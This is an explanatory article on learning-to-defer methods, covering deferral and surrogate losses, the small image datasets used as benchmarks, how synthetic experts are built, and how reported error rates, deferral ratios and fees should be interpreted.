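# Benchmarking learning-to-defer methods on small image datasets with synthetic experts

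## What is learning to defer, and why is it tested on small images?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies how to divide decisions between a model and one or more outside experts. Suppose a system has to name the animal in a photograph that is 32 pixels on each side. It can answer "cat" itself, or it can pass the photograph to an expert and adopt the expert's answer. A learned rule makes that choice for each photograph, without access to the right answer.

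The *classifier* is the model that can answer by itself. An *expert* is any other predictor that can be given the photograph, such as a radiologist, a content moderator, or a larger neural network that costs more to run. The *router* (some papers say rejector or deferral function) is the rule that chooses among them, and whichever one it picks answers alone. This separates learning to defer from two other ways of combining people and machines that *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) describes. In human oversight, a person sees the model's answer and accepts or overrules it. In the other approach, the person and the machine correct each other over several rounds.

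Learning to defer usually has a practical motivation. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) point to Facebook, where an algorithm filters the posts that are easy to judge and human moderators screen the rest, and to hospitals, where a model might triage chest X-rays for radiologists. Yet researchers mostly compare new methods using simulated experts on four datasets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

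### The deferral loss

The *deferral loss* measures how good the router's choice was. It charges for the mistake of whoever answered and ignores everyone else. For the case where classifier and router learn together, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) define a loss on a single image that amounts to this:

$$L(h,r;x,y)=\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]$$

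Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is its true label, and $h(x)$ is the label the classifier gives. The router's choice, $r(x)$, is 0 when the classifier keeps the image and $j$ when the image goes to expert $j$, out of $J$ experts. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only the chosen predictor's term can be nonzero. The cost of sending the image to expert $j$ is $c_j(x,y)$, which most experiments set to 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right.

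Suppose a picture shows a cat. The classifier labels it "dog", expert 1 answers "cat" and expert 2 answers "frog". The loss is 1 if the classifier keeps the picture, 0 if it goes to expert 1, and 1 if it goes to expert 2. The goal of training is to minimize the average loss over many pictures.

*Joint training* (called single-stage in the papers) adjusts $h$ and $r$ together. A common method uses one network with one output per class and one per expert. If the largest output belongs to a class, the system predicts that class; if it belongs to an expert, the system sends the image to that expert. Mozannar and Sontag used a network with eleven outputs for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and a single expert.

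*Two-stage training* fixes all the predictors beforehand and trains only the router. The existing classifier, if there is one, simply becomes another entry in the list of experts, and the first term of the loss disappears:

$$L(r;x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j],\qquad c_j(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[g_j(x)\neq y]+\beta_j$$

In this formula, $g_j(x)$ is the answer of predictor $j$, and $\beta_j$ is a fee for consulting it. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) use the fee to represent how much computation a predictor requires. With a fee of 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 for a correct answer from that predictor and 1.1 for a wrong one. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for a fee in joint training, so fees are not limited to the two-stage case.

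Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example that shows how joint training can help. The data fall into two groups, and the expert is always right on the larger one. The classifier can only separate the two labels with a straight line. A line fitted to all the data separates the labels poorly in both groups. A line fitted to the smaller group alone works well there, and the router can send the larger group to the expert. But training the classifier without accounting for the expert does not favor this second line. In 200 random trials on similar data, one version of their joint method beat separately trained models by an average of 6.39 percentage points in *system accuracy*, the share of inputs answered correctly by whichever of the classifier or expert the router chose.

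A two-stage router gives up that gain because the classifier can no longer adapt. Cortes and colleagues defend the arrangement because strong predictors, such as families of large language models, already exist, and retraining them alongside a router can cost too much. Their makers may also have trained them on private data and released only the finished models.

### The ideal rule

Suppose for a moment that the true probabilities were known. For one expert Mozannar and Sontag derived the best possible rule, and Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, state it for several. Write $\eta_k(x)$ for the probability that the true class is $k$, given the image, and $\alpha_j(x)$ for the probability that expert $j$ is right, given the image. The classifier should name the most probable class. The router should let it answer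 if

$$\max_k \eta_k(x)\;\geq\;\max_j \alpha_j(x)$$

and should otherwise send the image to the expert with the largest $\alpha_j(x)$. In words: defer when the best expert's chance of being right on this input exceeds the classifier's.

Suppose the classifier has a 0.6 chance of being right about a certain picture, and two experts have chances of 0.5 and 0.8. The expected losses are then 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, so the picture should go to the second expert. If only the first expert were available, the classifier should keep the picture. A fee of 0.25 for consulting the second expert would raise that expert's expected loss to 0.45, above the classifier's 0.4, so the classifier should answer.

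All these chances are for one picture, so an expert's overall record doesn't determine whether it is the right choice. An expert with a poor record can still be the right choice for a picture of a ship. The experts' chances need not add up to 1 (here they add up to 1.3), because several experts can be right at once. Class probabilities must add up to 1, and Montreuil and colleagues attribute many of the problems with joint training to methods that put both kinds of number on a single scale.

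### Why training needs a surrogate loss

The true probabilities are unknown, so the system has to learn from examples, but the deferral loss is hard to minimise directly. Neural network training repeatedly calculates which small change in the weights would lower the loss, then makes that change. A small change usually leaves the chosen label and expert the same, so the deferral loss doesn't move until a choice flips and the loss jumps. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the deferral loss during training.

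Minimizing a surrogate loss may not minimize the deferral loss it stands in for, so much of the theory in this field concerns which surrogates are safe to use. Two guarantees are common. *Bayes-consistency* means that if the learner can choose any function, minimizing the surrogate loss also minimizes the deferral loss. *Realizable H-consistency* means that if some model in H, the set of models the learner can choose from, has zero deferral loss, then the model in H with the lowest surrogate loss also has zero deferral loss.

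Neither guarantee implies the other, and neither covers most experiments, because a real network cannot represent every function and can seldom reach a deferral loss of zero. Mao and colleagues cover some of these cases with *H-consistency bounds*, which limit how far the deferral loss can be above its best value in H, given how far the surrogate loss is above its own best value. All three guarantees concern expected losses over the whole population of inputs. They do not ensure that training on 50,000 images will get close to the minimum, so researchers who have proved consistency still run experiments.

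### From refusing to answer to choosing an expert

Learning to defer builds on *rejection learning*, an older idea that papers usually trace to C. K. Chow's work from 1970. In rejection learning, a classifier may refuse to answer, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty $c$. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is at least $1-c$. If $c$ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.7, so the classifier in the example above, with a 0.6 chance of being right, would refuse. This policy does not take into account who handles the refused case or how well they handle it.

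Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly*. They replaced rejection learning's fixed penalty for passing on an input with the loss of the actual decision-maker downstream, and proved that rejection learning is the special case in which that loss is the same on every input. For example, suppose a model detects melanoma and passes uncertain cases to a doctor. If the model is weak on melanomas without pigment, a rejection learner would pass those on. But if the doctor is even weaker on them, the model should make the prediction itself. Their experiments already used simulated decision-makers, on what they call semi-synthetic data, because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate.

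Madras and colleagues worked with yes-or-no decisions. With more than two classes, the existing surrogate losses for a separate classifier and rejector were not consistent. Mozannar and Sontag found a consistent one in 2020 by treating "defer" as an extra class. They also introduced tests on CIFAR images, with a simulated expert who knows some of the classes and guesses on the rest.

That work had a single expert. Mao and colleagues credit Verma and others (2023) with first extending such losses to several experts, and a paper of their own from the same year with introducing the two-stage version. Mao and colleagues (2025) and Cortes and colleagues (2026) test their methods on the same four datasets.

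### The four datasets

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | 32 × 32 | 10 | 73,257 | 26,032 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 100,000 | 10,000 (labels withheld) |

The two CIFAR sets contain colour photographs from a larger collection called 80 million tiny images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as six animals and four vehicles, with no overlap. CIFAR-100 has 100 finer classes in 20 groups. The aquatic mammals group, for instance, contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Both sets are balanced, with 1,000 test images per class in CIFAR-10 and 100 in CIFAR-100.

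SVHN stands for Street View House Numbers. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cut single digits out of Google Street View photographs and paid online workers to transcribe them. They also released 531,131 easier digits as extra training data. They estimated human accuracy on the test set at 98.0%.

Some digits are more common than others in house numbers. *Learning Consistent Deep Generative Models from Sparse Data via Prediction Constraints* (2020) reports that the digit 1 accounts for 20% of the SVHN test images and the digit 2 for 16%, against 7% for 0 and 6% each for 8 and 9. This matters when an expert is defined by the classes it knows. Any three classes make up exactly 30% of the test images in CIFAR-10, but in SVHN the digits 0, 1 and 2 make up about 43% and the digits 7, 8 and 9 only about 20%. *The SVHN Dataset Is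 Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* also reports that the official training and test sets come from different distributions, but this seems harmless here because the paper finds little effect on classification.

Tiny ImageNet comes from a Stanford computer vision course, where students without a project of their own could compete on it. It has 200 classes, each with 500 training, 50 validation and 50 test images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. Students sent their predictions to a server for scoring, and the test images came without labels, according to Olympus' software documentation page *Tiny ImageNet*. Computing a deferral loss requires the true label of every image, so anyone without that server has to use the 10,000 validation images or set aside part of the training set.

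These datasets are appealing partly because they need little storage and computation. CIFAR-10 is a download of about 160 megabytes, and networks of modest size learn it well, so it is practical to repeat experiments many times. Mao and colleagues report three joint and two two-stage methods on four datasets, with five runs each. That comes to a hundred trained systems, each trained for 200 passes through its training images.

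The labels matter more, because training a router requires knowing whether each expert would have classified each training image correctly. With two human experts and CIFAR-10, that would mean 100,000 judgements for training and another 20,000 for testing. Mozannar and Sontag concede that collecting expert labels for whole datasets may be prohibitively expensive. A simulated expert needs only the true label and a rule for when to repeat it and when to get it wrong. A few lines of code can therefore simulate two experts or twenty, as skilled or as narrow as the researcher likes. Because the researcher wrote the rule, they also know the expert's strengths exactly, which is never possible with a person.

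A drawback of these small images is that a good classifier leaves few errors for an expert to correct. On CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag could have used a type of network that reaches 96.2% accuracy alone. They chose a smaller version and skipped the usual step of adding altered copies of the images to the training set, so that their classifier reached 90.47% and deferral had more errors to remove.

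## How is a synthetic expert built?

The code for most synthetic (simulated) experts contains a list of the classes the expert knows (its domain), a rule for labeling images inside the domain, and another for images outside it. These rules usually don't use the image's pixels.

### Right on some classes, guessing on the rest

Mozannar and Sontag put the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in a fixed order and chose a number $k$. Their expert gives the true label whenever the image belongs to one of the first $k$ classes. For any other image, it picks one of the ten classes uniformly at random.

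The CIFAR-10 classes are usually numbered alphabetically: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck. With $k=5$, the expert labels every image from the first five classes correctly, however unclear the image is. Given a ship, it answers "ship" one time in ten and "cat" just as often. A person who always recognised the first five classes could rule them out and guess among the other five, which would be right one time in five.

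For CIFAR-100 they raised $k$ in steps of 10 and made the expert fallible. Inside its domain it is right with probability 0.94, which they chose to match the best network at the time, with its score of 93.8%. Beaver is among the first ten classes, so even the narrowest of these experts labels beavers correctly 94% of the time, but it labels whales correctly only 1% of the time.

The overall accuracy of such an expert follows from two cases. Let $q$ be the domain share, the fraction of classes that the expert knows, and let all $n$ classes be equally common. A random image falls inside the domain with probability $q$, and an infallible expert is then right. It falls outside with probability $1-q$, and a random guess is then right with probability $1/n$. Together:

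$$\text{accuracy}=q+\frac{1-q}{n}$$

For $q=0.7$, the expert's accuracy is $0.7+0.03=0.73$ with ten classes and $0.7+0.0015=0.7015$ with 200. If the expert is right only with probability $a$ inside its domain, the first term becomes $aq$, so an expert who knows half of CIFAR-100 with $a=0.94$ has an accuracy of 47.5%.

Because some digits are more common than others in SVHN, $q$ has to be the share of images rather than classes. An expert who knows the digits 0 to 6, which make up about 80% of the test images, is right about 82% of the time.

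### Specialists who divide up the classes

Cortes and colleagues assigned each class to exactly one expert. In one set-up, three experts cover the first 70%, the next 20% and the last 10% of the classes. The other two set-ups split the classes 50/20/20/10 among four experts and 40/20/20/10/10 among five. Each expert is always right on its own classes and guesses at random on the rest.

On CIFAR-10, the 70/20/10 split assigns classes in alphabetical order. Expert 1 gets the seven classes from airplane to frog, expert 2 gets horse and ship, and expert 3 gets truck. Given a picture of a ship, expert 2 labels it correctly, while the other two guess and each have a one-in-ten chance of being right.

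The formula gives these accuracies for the domain shares they used:

| Domain share | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 70.15% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 50.5% | 50.25% |
| 40% | 46.0% | 40.6% | 40.3% |
| 20% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 19.0% | 10.9% | 10.45% |

Lucky guesses matter most for the narrow experts on CIFAR-10. The truck expert correctly labels all 5,000 trucks in the training set, but also about 4,500 other images by luck. A router trained on its answers has to learn that those 4,500 images have nothing in common. On Tiny ImageNet, an expert whose domain covers the same share of the dataset correctly labels 10,000 training images through skill and only about 450 by luck.

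In an earlier design by Mao and colleagues, experts never get an answer right by luck. Expert 1 always answers with one of the first 30% of the classes, and is right whenever the true label is among them. Expert 2 does the same with the next 30%. On CIFAR-10, expert 1 can only answer "airplane", "automobile" or "bird", so it is always wrong about ships. Its accuracy is exactly 30%, however many classes there are.

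For joint training they used only these two experts. Neither can classify frogs, horses, ships or trucks, so the classifier has to learn those classes. For two-stage training they added a third expert that covers those four classes, the remaining 40%, so exactly one expert is right about each image.

This fits the theory of Mao and colleagues, whose proof of realizable H-consistency for more than two experts assumes that at most one expert is right about any given input. Experts that guess outside their domains violate this assumption. With the 70/20/10 split on CIFAR-10, at least one expert outside its domain is also right on $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of images, if the experts guess independently. Mao and colleagues leave a fuller study of overlapping domains to future work.

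### Specialists with some general knowledge

The synthetic experts in *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) know something about subjects near their speciality, as most specialists do. Each expert specialises in two of the 50 CIFAR-100 classes that show living things, such as mammals, fish and insects. It is right 94% of the time on those two classes and 75% of the time on the other 48 classes of living things. It guesses on the remaining 50 classes.

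Suppose the picture shows a beaver. An expert whose speciality includes beavers has a 94% chance of naming it, and one who specialises in other animals has a 75% chance. If the picture shows a bottle, both have a 1% chance. The overall accuracy of each expert is

$$0.02\times0.94+0.48\times0.75+0.50\times0.01\approx0.384$$

The speciality adds less than half a percentage point to an expert's overall accuracy. An expert without one, with 75% accuracy on all 50 living classes, would score 38.0%. The experts are mostly interchangeable on living classes, and they are often right about the same images. In a pool of twenty, about fifteen classify a beaver image correctly on average.

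Liu and colleagues used a similar rule on ImageNet, the larger photograph collection behind Tiny ImageNet. Each expert specialises in five of its 120 dog classes, with 88% accuracy there, 75% on other dogs and random guesses on everything else. (For the experiment that opens the paper, they give the first figure as 85%.)

In one of two variants, accuracy inside the speciality rises in equal steps across the pool of experts, from 88% to 94% for animals and from 75% to 88% for dogs. The weakest dog expert is therefore no better on its own breeds than on others.

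In the other variant, the specialities overlap by 5 classes for animals and 50 for dogs, and together they always cover every animal or dog class. Adding experts therefore makes each speciality narrower. If neighbouring specialities share five classes, four animal experts need about 16 classes each, while twenty need only about 7. When specialities don't overlap, each new expert instead adds two classes to the total covered, which grows from 8 with four experts to 40 with twenty.

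### Experts who are right and wrong together

Montreuil and colleagues wanted to enlarge the pool of experts without making it more useful. On CIFAR-10, they used 8, 16 or 32 "nested redundant" experts and drew the correctness of all of them from one shared hidden variable.

A simple scheme draws one random number between 0 and 1 for each image and uses it for every expert. An expert with 70% accuracy is right if the number is below 0.7, and one with 60% accuracy is right if it is below 0.6. If the number is 0.65, only the first expert is right. The weaker expert is therefore never right on an image that the stronger one gets wrong.

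If the draw also takes no account of the image, the ideal rule becomes very simple. Each expert's chance of being right, $\alpha_j(x)$, is then the same number $a_j$ for every picture. Write $a^*$ for the largest of these numbers. The classifier should answer when

$$\max_k \eta_k(x)\geq a^*$$

and otherwise the best expert should. That is a threshold on the classifier's confidence, provided that its confidence matches its true chance of being right. With $a^*=0.7$, the classifier keeps a truck that it recognises with probability 0.98 and passes on a frog that it recognises with probability 0.55. What the pictures show makes no difference beyond that. A rejection learner with a fixed penalty of $1-a^*=0.3$ would pass on exactly the same images.

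The router then only has to learn which expert in the pool is best and how often that expert is right. Adding copies of the best expert changes neither, so the ideal rule stays the same. If a method gets worse as the pool grows, the cause is its training, since the decision hasn't become harder. However, this setup can't test whether a method finds specialists, because the pool has none.

### Neural networks as experts

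A trained network can also serve as an expert, in which case its mistakes depend on the images. The 2023 paper that introduced two-stage training used larger ResNets, a common family of image networks that come in different depths. A larger network tends to be more accurate across all classes, so the router's main task is to detect which images are hard enough to need one.

Cortes and colleagues instead made specialists by restricting each network's training data. They trained each one on all the training images from its own classes and 1% of those from the others. In the 70/20/10 set-up on CIFAR-10, expert 1 trained on 35,000 images from its seven classes and 150 from the other three. Expert 3 trained on 5,000 images of trucks and 450 from the other nine classes. They also trained a more lopsided pair, with 90% and 10% of the classes.

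When these experts classify images from classes they were barely trained on, their guesses favour some classes over others. Expert 1 was trained on 5,000 images of automobiles and only 50 of trucks, so it will probably label many trucks as automobiles. About 92% of expert 3's training images are trucks, and it may well label almost any image a truck. High accuracy on trucks would then be weak evidence that it can recognise them.

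Expert networks usually make fewer mistakes on the images they were trained on than on new ones. A router trained on the same images may therefore defer to them too often on the test set. A synthetic expert behaves the same way on the training and test sets.

Cortes and colleagues call these networks "real experts" to distinguish them from the synthetic ones, although no person is involved. Liu and colleagues use the similar phrase "real-world experts" for people, namely eight professional annotators who labelled microscope images of collagen fibres and two pathologists who labelled images of colon tissue. However, the larger pools for the colon images contain simulated experts modelled on the two pathologists. Montreuil and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by writing "model experts" and "human annotators".

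### How the assumptions differ

| Type of expert | What decides whether it is right | Answers outside the domain | How many are right at once | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, first $k$ classes | True class, plus chance | Random guess | At most one | None |
| 30/30/40 specialists | True class | Always wrong | Exactly one | None |
| 70/20/10 specialists | True class, plus chance | Random guess | One, plus any lucky guessers | None, or the domain share |
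| Animal and dog specialists | True class, plus chance | 75% right on related classes, random on the rest | Usually most, on animals or dogs | None |
| Redundant experts | Shared random draw | No domain | Often many or none | None |
| Networks trained on chosen classes | The image | Probably biased towards familiar classes | Depends on the networks | None, or the domain share |

**Class or image.** When skill depends only on the true class, the router needs no separate knowledge of where the expert struggles. Let $P(x)$ be the total probability of all the classes in the expert's domain, given the image. For an expert who is perfect inside the domain and guesses outside it, the chance of being right is

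$$\alpha(x)=P(x)+\frac{1-P(x)}{n}$$

Suppose a picture is a cat with probability 0.5, a dog with probability 0.3 and a truck with probability 0.2, and the expert is always right on the first six classes of CIFAR-10, which include cat and dog. Then $P(x)=0.8$ and the expert is correct with probability $\alpha(x)=0.82$, far above the classifier's 0.5. The expert helps more when the cat is harder to tell from the dog, because its answers for those classes are effectively copied from the label.

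By the same formula, if the expert is never wrong inside its domain, the ideal router defers whenever the most likely class is in that domain, unless the classifier is completely certain. If the expert's accuracy there is 0.94, as in Mozannar and Sontag's version for CIFAR-100, the classifier should label an image itself when it gives an in-domain class such as beaver a probability of 0.97.

Cortes and colleagues defend using classes to define expertise as a clear way to model specialisation, and as a stand-in for other ways of dividing up the inputs. They add that their method still works when an expert's skill depends on features of the image. But image networks are good at recognising classes, so a router may learn to identify trucks much more easily than images that a given expert tends to get wrong.

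A synthetic expert's accuracy can depend on something other than the class. For a set of 24,783 tweets, Mozannar and Sontag built experts whose accuracy depended on whether a language model classified the tweet as African-American English. One version labeled those tweets correctly with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.9, and another reversed the two probabilities.

**Random or systematic errors.** The deferral loss adds 1 for any wrong answer, so it makes no difference whether an expert calls a truck an automobile or a frog. But it matters whether the router can predict the error. If a network regularly mistakes trucks for automobiles, the router can learn that pattern, but it can't learn which random guesses will be correct.

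**Shared errors.** Two experts' separate accuracies don't determine how often both are wrong. Montreuil and colleagues set this rate in an experiment on artificial, non-image data. On a rare group of inputs, a specialist is right 75% of the time and a generalist 60%. Both are right in 55% of cases and both are wrong in 20%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 10%.

The ideal rule sends these inputs to the specialist either way, because it compares each expert's own chance of being right. But at least one expert is right in 80% of cases under the shared pattern and in 90% under independence. The overlap can also affect training, because some surrogate losses reward only the expert that the router already favours when both are right.

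Most of these experiments apply no penalty for consulting an expert. Cortes and colleagues ran theirs both without a penalty and with one equal to each expert's domain share, so the penalties in the 70/20/10 set-up were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Experts with broader knowledge therefore get larger penalties, but the values aren't based on any measured running time or salary.

Fees can change which expert should answer. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture shows either a frog, which is in expert 1's domain, or a truck, which is in expert 3's. Let $p$ be the probability that it is a frog. Each expert is always right inside its domain and wrong with probability 0.9 outside it, so with fees of 0.7 for expert 1 and 0.1 for expert 3, the expected costs are $0.7+0.9(1-p)$ and $0.1+0.9p$. Expert 1 is then the better choice only if $p$ exceeds five sixths, compared with one half if there were no fees.

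## What do the reported error rates and expert usage ratios mean?

Papers that compare deferral methods usually report an average loss and the percentage of images sent to each expert. The loss measures how well the system performed, while the percentages only describe how the router divided the images. Two routers with the same percentages can make very different numbers of mistakes.

### Accuracy, coverage and deferral ratios

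Without fees, the average deferral loss over the test images is the error rate. A loss of 0.04 means that 4% of the final answers were wrong, so system accuracy was 96%.

*Coverage* is the share of images that the classifier keeps for itself. An expert's *deferral ratio* is the percentage of images that the router sends to that expert. Coverage and the deferral ratios add up to 100%. In the two-stage experiments of Cortes and colleagues there is no separate classifier, so the deferral ratios alone add up to 100%. (They use the word "coverage" for an expert's domain share.)

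Some papers also report the classifier's accuracy on the images it keeps. These quantities fit together as follows:

$$\text{system accuracy}=C\,a_0+\sum_{j=1}^{J}d_j\,a_j$$

Here $C$ is coverage, and $a_0$ is the classifier's accuracy on the images it keeps. $d_j$ is the fraction of images sent to expert $j$, and $a_j$ is that expert's accuracy on them.

The first three columns of the table below come from Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR-10 images, each labelled by about fifty online workers. Their simulated expert picks one of these labels at random. They compare a version of their joint method with a confidence method, which models the classifier and the expert separately and picks whichever seems more likely to be right. The last column is calculated from the formula.

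| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on kept images | Expert accuracy on deferred images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint method | 96.3% | 51.7% | 99.2% | about 93% |
| Confidence method | 95.1% | 79.5% | 96.1% | about 91% |

The joint method leads by 3.1 points in classifier accuracy, measured on the images the classifier keeps, but by only 1.2 points in system accuracy. Part of the 3.1-point lead probably comes from its classifier keeping fewer images. The same classifier will score higher on the easiest half of the images than on the easiest four fifths. Classifier accuracy is therefore a fair way to compare methods only when they keep a similar share of the images.

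The expert is right on 95.2% of all images, but on only 91% to 93% of those the router sends it. Images that are hard for the network seem to be somewhat harder for people too. An expert's overall accuracy can therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the cases it receives.

### Same ratios, different errors

Suppose a test set has ten images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, and three experts with the 70/20/10 split. Two routers assign the images like this:

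| Image | Expert who knows the class | Router A's choice | Router B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Automobile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Frog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Horse | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Ship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Truck | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Both routers send seven images to expert 1, two to expert 2 and one to expert 3, so both have deferral ratios of 70%, 20% and 10%. Router A makes no errors. Router B sends the cat, the dog, the horse and the truck to experts that can only guess. If all four guesses are wrong, its loss is 0.4.

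A router could match these ratios without looking at the images, by choosing experts 1, 2 and 3 at random with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. An image would then reach the expert who knows it with probability $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$. In the other 46% of cases the expert would guess, and nine guesses in ten would be wrong, giving an error rate of about 41%.

Something similar happened on Tiny ImageNet, where Cortes and colleagues compare their new method, MILD, with TDEF, the two-stage method that Mao and others introduced in 2023. With the 70/20/10 experts and no fees, MILD's deferral ratios were 70.7%, 19.3% and 10.1%, almost exactly the domain shares, yet 33.7% of its answers were wrong. These experts make no mistakes on the classes they know, so at least a third of the images went to the wrong expert.

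A ratio far from ideal proves that a router is making mistakes. In the same experiment, TDEF sent only 0.04% of images to expert 3, who knows 10% of them, so it misrouted at least about a tenth of the test set. But its error rate was 34.9%, so the ratios don't show most of its misrouting. Cortes and colleagues attribute MILD's lower losses to a more nearly optimal allocation of experts, but in this experiment MILD's error rate was only 1.2 points lower than TDEF's, even though its ratios were much closer to ideal.

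The ratios are also averages over five training runs, and the paper doesn't report how much they varied between runs. A reported 20% could come from five runs near 20% or from runs with widely different ratios.

### The ideal ratios on SVHN

Even a router that makes no mistakes won't have deferral ratios of 70%, 20% and 10% on SVHN, because some digits are more common than others. The test set contains:

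| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 1,744 | 5,099 | 4,149 | 2,882 | 2,523 | 2,384 | 1,977 | 2,019 | 1,660 | 1,595 |

If expert 1 knows the digits 0 to 6, it should receive 20,758 of the 26,032 images, or 79.7%. The same calculation gives the ideal ratios for every expert in the three set-ups:

| Domain shares | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
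|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10 | 79.7% | 14.1% | 6.1% | – | – |
| 50/20/20/10 | 63.0% | 16.8% | 14.1% | 6.1% | – |
| 40/20/20/10/10 | 53.3% | 18.8% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 6.1% |

These figures assume the classes run from 0 to 9. In the original SVHN files, the digit 0 comes last, as class 10, and using that order would change the first row to 80.8%, 12.5% and 6.7%.

MILD's usage ratios with the 70/20/10 experts were 80.3%, 13.4% and 6.3%. These are within a point of ideal for the digits in the test set, although MILD seems to overuse expert 1 by ten points when its ratios are compared with the domain shares.

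### What a loss with fees should be compared with

When Cortes and colleagues add no penalty for using an expert, a perfect router has a loss of 0. When they add a penalty equal to the chosen expert's domain share, the loss is no longer an error rate, and even a perfect router has a loss above 0.

Let $q_j$ be expert $j$'s domain share. On a dataset where all classes are equally common, a perfect router sends a fraction $q_j$ of the images to expert $j$ and pays a fee of $q_j$ for each. Every answer is right, so the average loss consists entirely of fees:

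$$\sum_{j} q_j\cdot q_j=0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.54$$

The same sum is 0.34 for the four experts with shares of 50/20/20/10, and 0.26 for the five with shares of 40/20/20/10/10. (A router that could foresee lucky guesses would pay less, because it could sometimes get a right answer from a cheaper expert, but nothing in the image reveals which guesses will be lucky.)

The *constant policy*, which sends every image to the same expert, gives a second reference point. If that expert has domain share $q$ and there are $n$ classes, the policy pays $q$ on every image. It also makes an error whenever the image is outside the domain and the guess fails:

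$$q+(1-q)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)=1-\frac{1-q}{n}$$

On CIFAR-10 this comes to 0.97 for expert 1, 0.92 for expert 2 and 0.91 for expert 3. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it is above 0.995 for all three. The fee cancels almost all of what an expert gains by knowing more classes, so a router can get much below 1 only by matching images to experts, not by always choosing the broadest one.

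On CIFAR-10 with the 70/20/10 experts, MILD's loss was 0.5779, 3% lower than TDEF's 0.5950. Even a perfect router would have had a loss of 0.54. MILD's loss was 0.038 above that minimum and TDEF's was 0.055 above it, so MILD's avoidable loss was nearly a third lower than TDEF's.

The ratios help explain the difference, because a router's average fee depends only on how often it uses each expert. MILD's ratios of 67.0%, 20.0% and 12.9% give an average fee of 0.522, which leaves 0.056 for errors. For TDEF, fees account for 0.506 and errors for 0.089. MILD's average fee is slightly higher, but it gives wrong answers on about 5.6% of images, compared with about 8.9% for TDEF.

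Subtracting the perfect router's loss also matters when comparing set-ups. On CIFAR-10, MILD's excess over the perfect router more than doubled, from 0.038 with three experts to 0.091 with five, even though MILD's own loss fell from 0.5779 to 0.3512. The perfect router's loss fell further, from 0.54 to 0.26.

SVHN needs a different reference point because Expert 1 should answer 79.7% of the images and has the highest fee. In the 70/20/10 set-up, a perfect router therefore has a loss of about 0.593. MILD's loss was 0.6170, an excess of 0.024. Subtracting 0.54 instead would make the excess look about three times as large.

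The excess depends on which images are misrouted as well as how many. With the fees of 0.7 and 0.1 from the frog-or-truck example, sending a frog to the truck expert adds 0.3 to the expected cost, while sending a truck to the frog expert adds 1.5. Favouring the expert with the lower fee in doubtful cases therefore lowers the loss, even though it moves the usage ratios away from the ideal.

### What the fee stands for

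The fee puts consultations and errors on the same scale. A fee of 0.7 means that consulting expert 1 ten times counts as much as seven wrong answers. Whether that exchange is reasonable depends on the application and can't be determined from the CIFAR images.

A fee based on domain share is only a stand-in for measured money, time or workload. It may be a fair one if broad experts are more expensive, just as a large language model usually costs more than a small one. But two networks with the same architecture need the same amount of computation whatever their training data, and this rule would still set the seven-class expert's fee at seven times the one-class expert's. The fee also doesn't change with the number of images an expert receives, so it can't represent a radiologist with a growing queue.

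Different fees could change which method wins. When Cortes and colleagues replaced the synthetic 70/20/10 experts on CIFAR-10 with trained networks, MILD's loss was 0.524 and TDEF's was 0.541. Splitting these losses in the same way gives:

| Method | Errors | Average fee | Loss | Loss if every fee were a quarter lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILD | 0.340 | 0.184 | 0.524 | 0.478 |
| TDEF | 0.271 | 0.271 | 0.541 | 0.474 |

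MILD gave more wrong answers than TDEF (34% against 27%), but it came out ahead once fees were counted because it sent two thirds of the images to the expert with the lowest fee. Its lead in this experiment depends on the size of the fees. If every fee had been a quarter lower and both methods had made the same choices, TDEF would have been slightly ahead. TDEF might not actually win at those fees, though, because both methods would have learned different routers.

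### Accuracy at a fixed deferral rate

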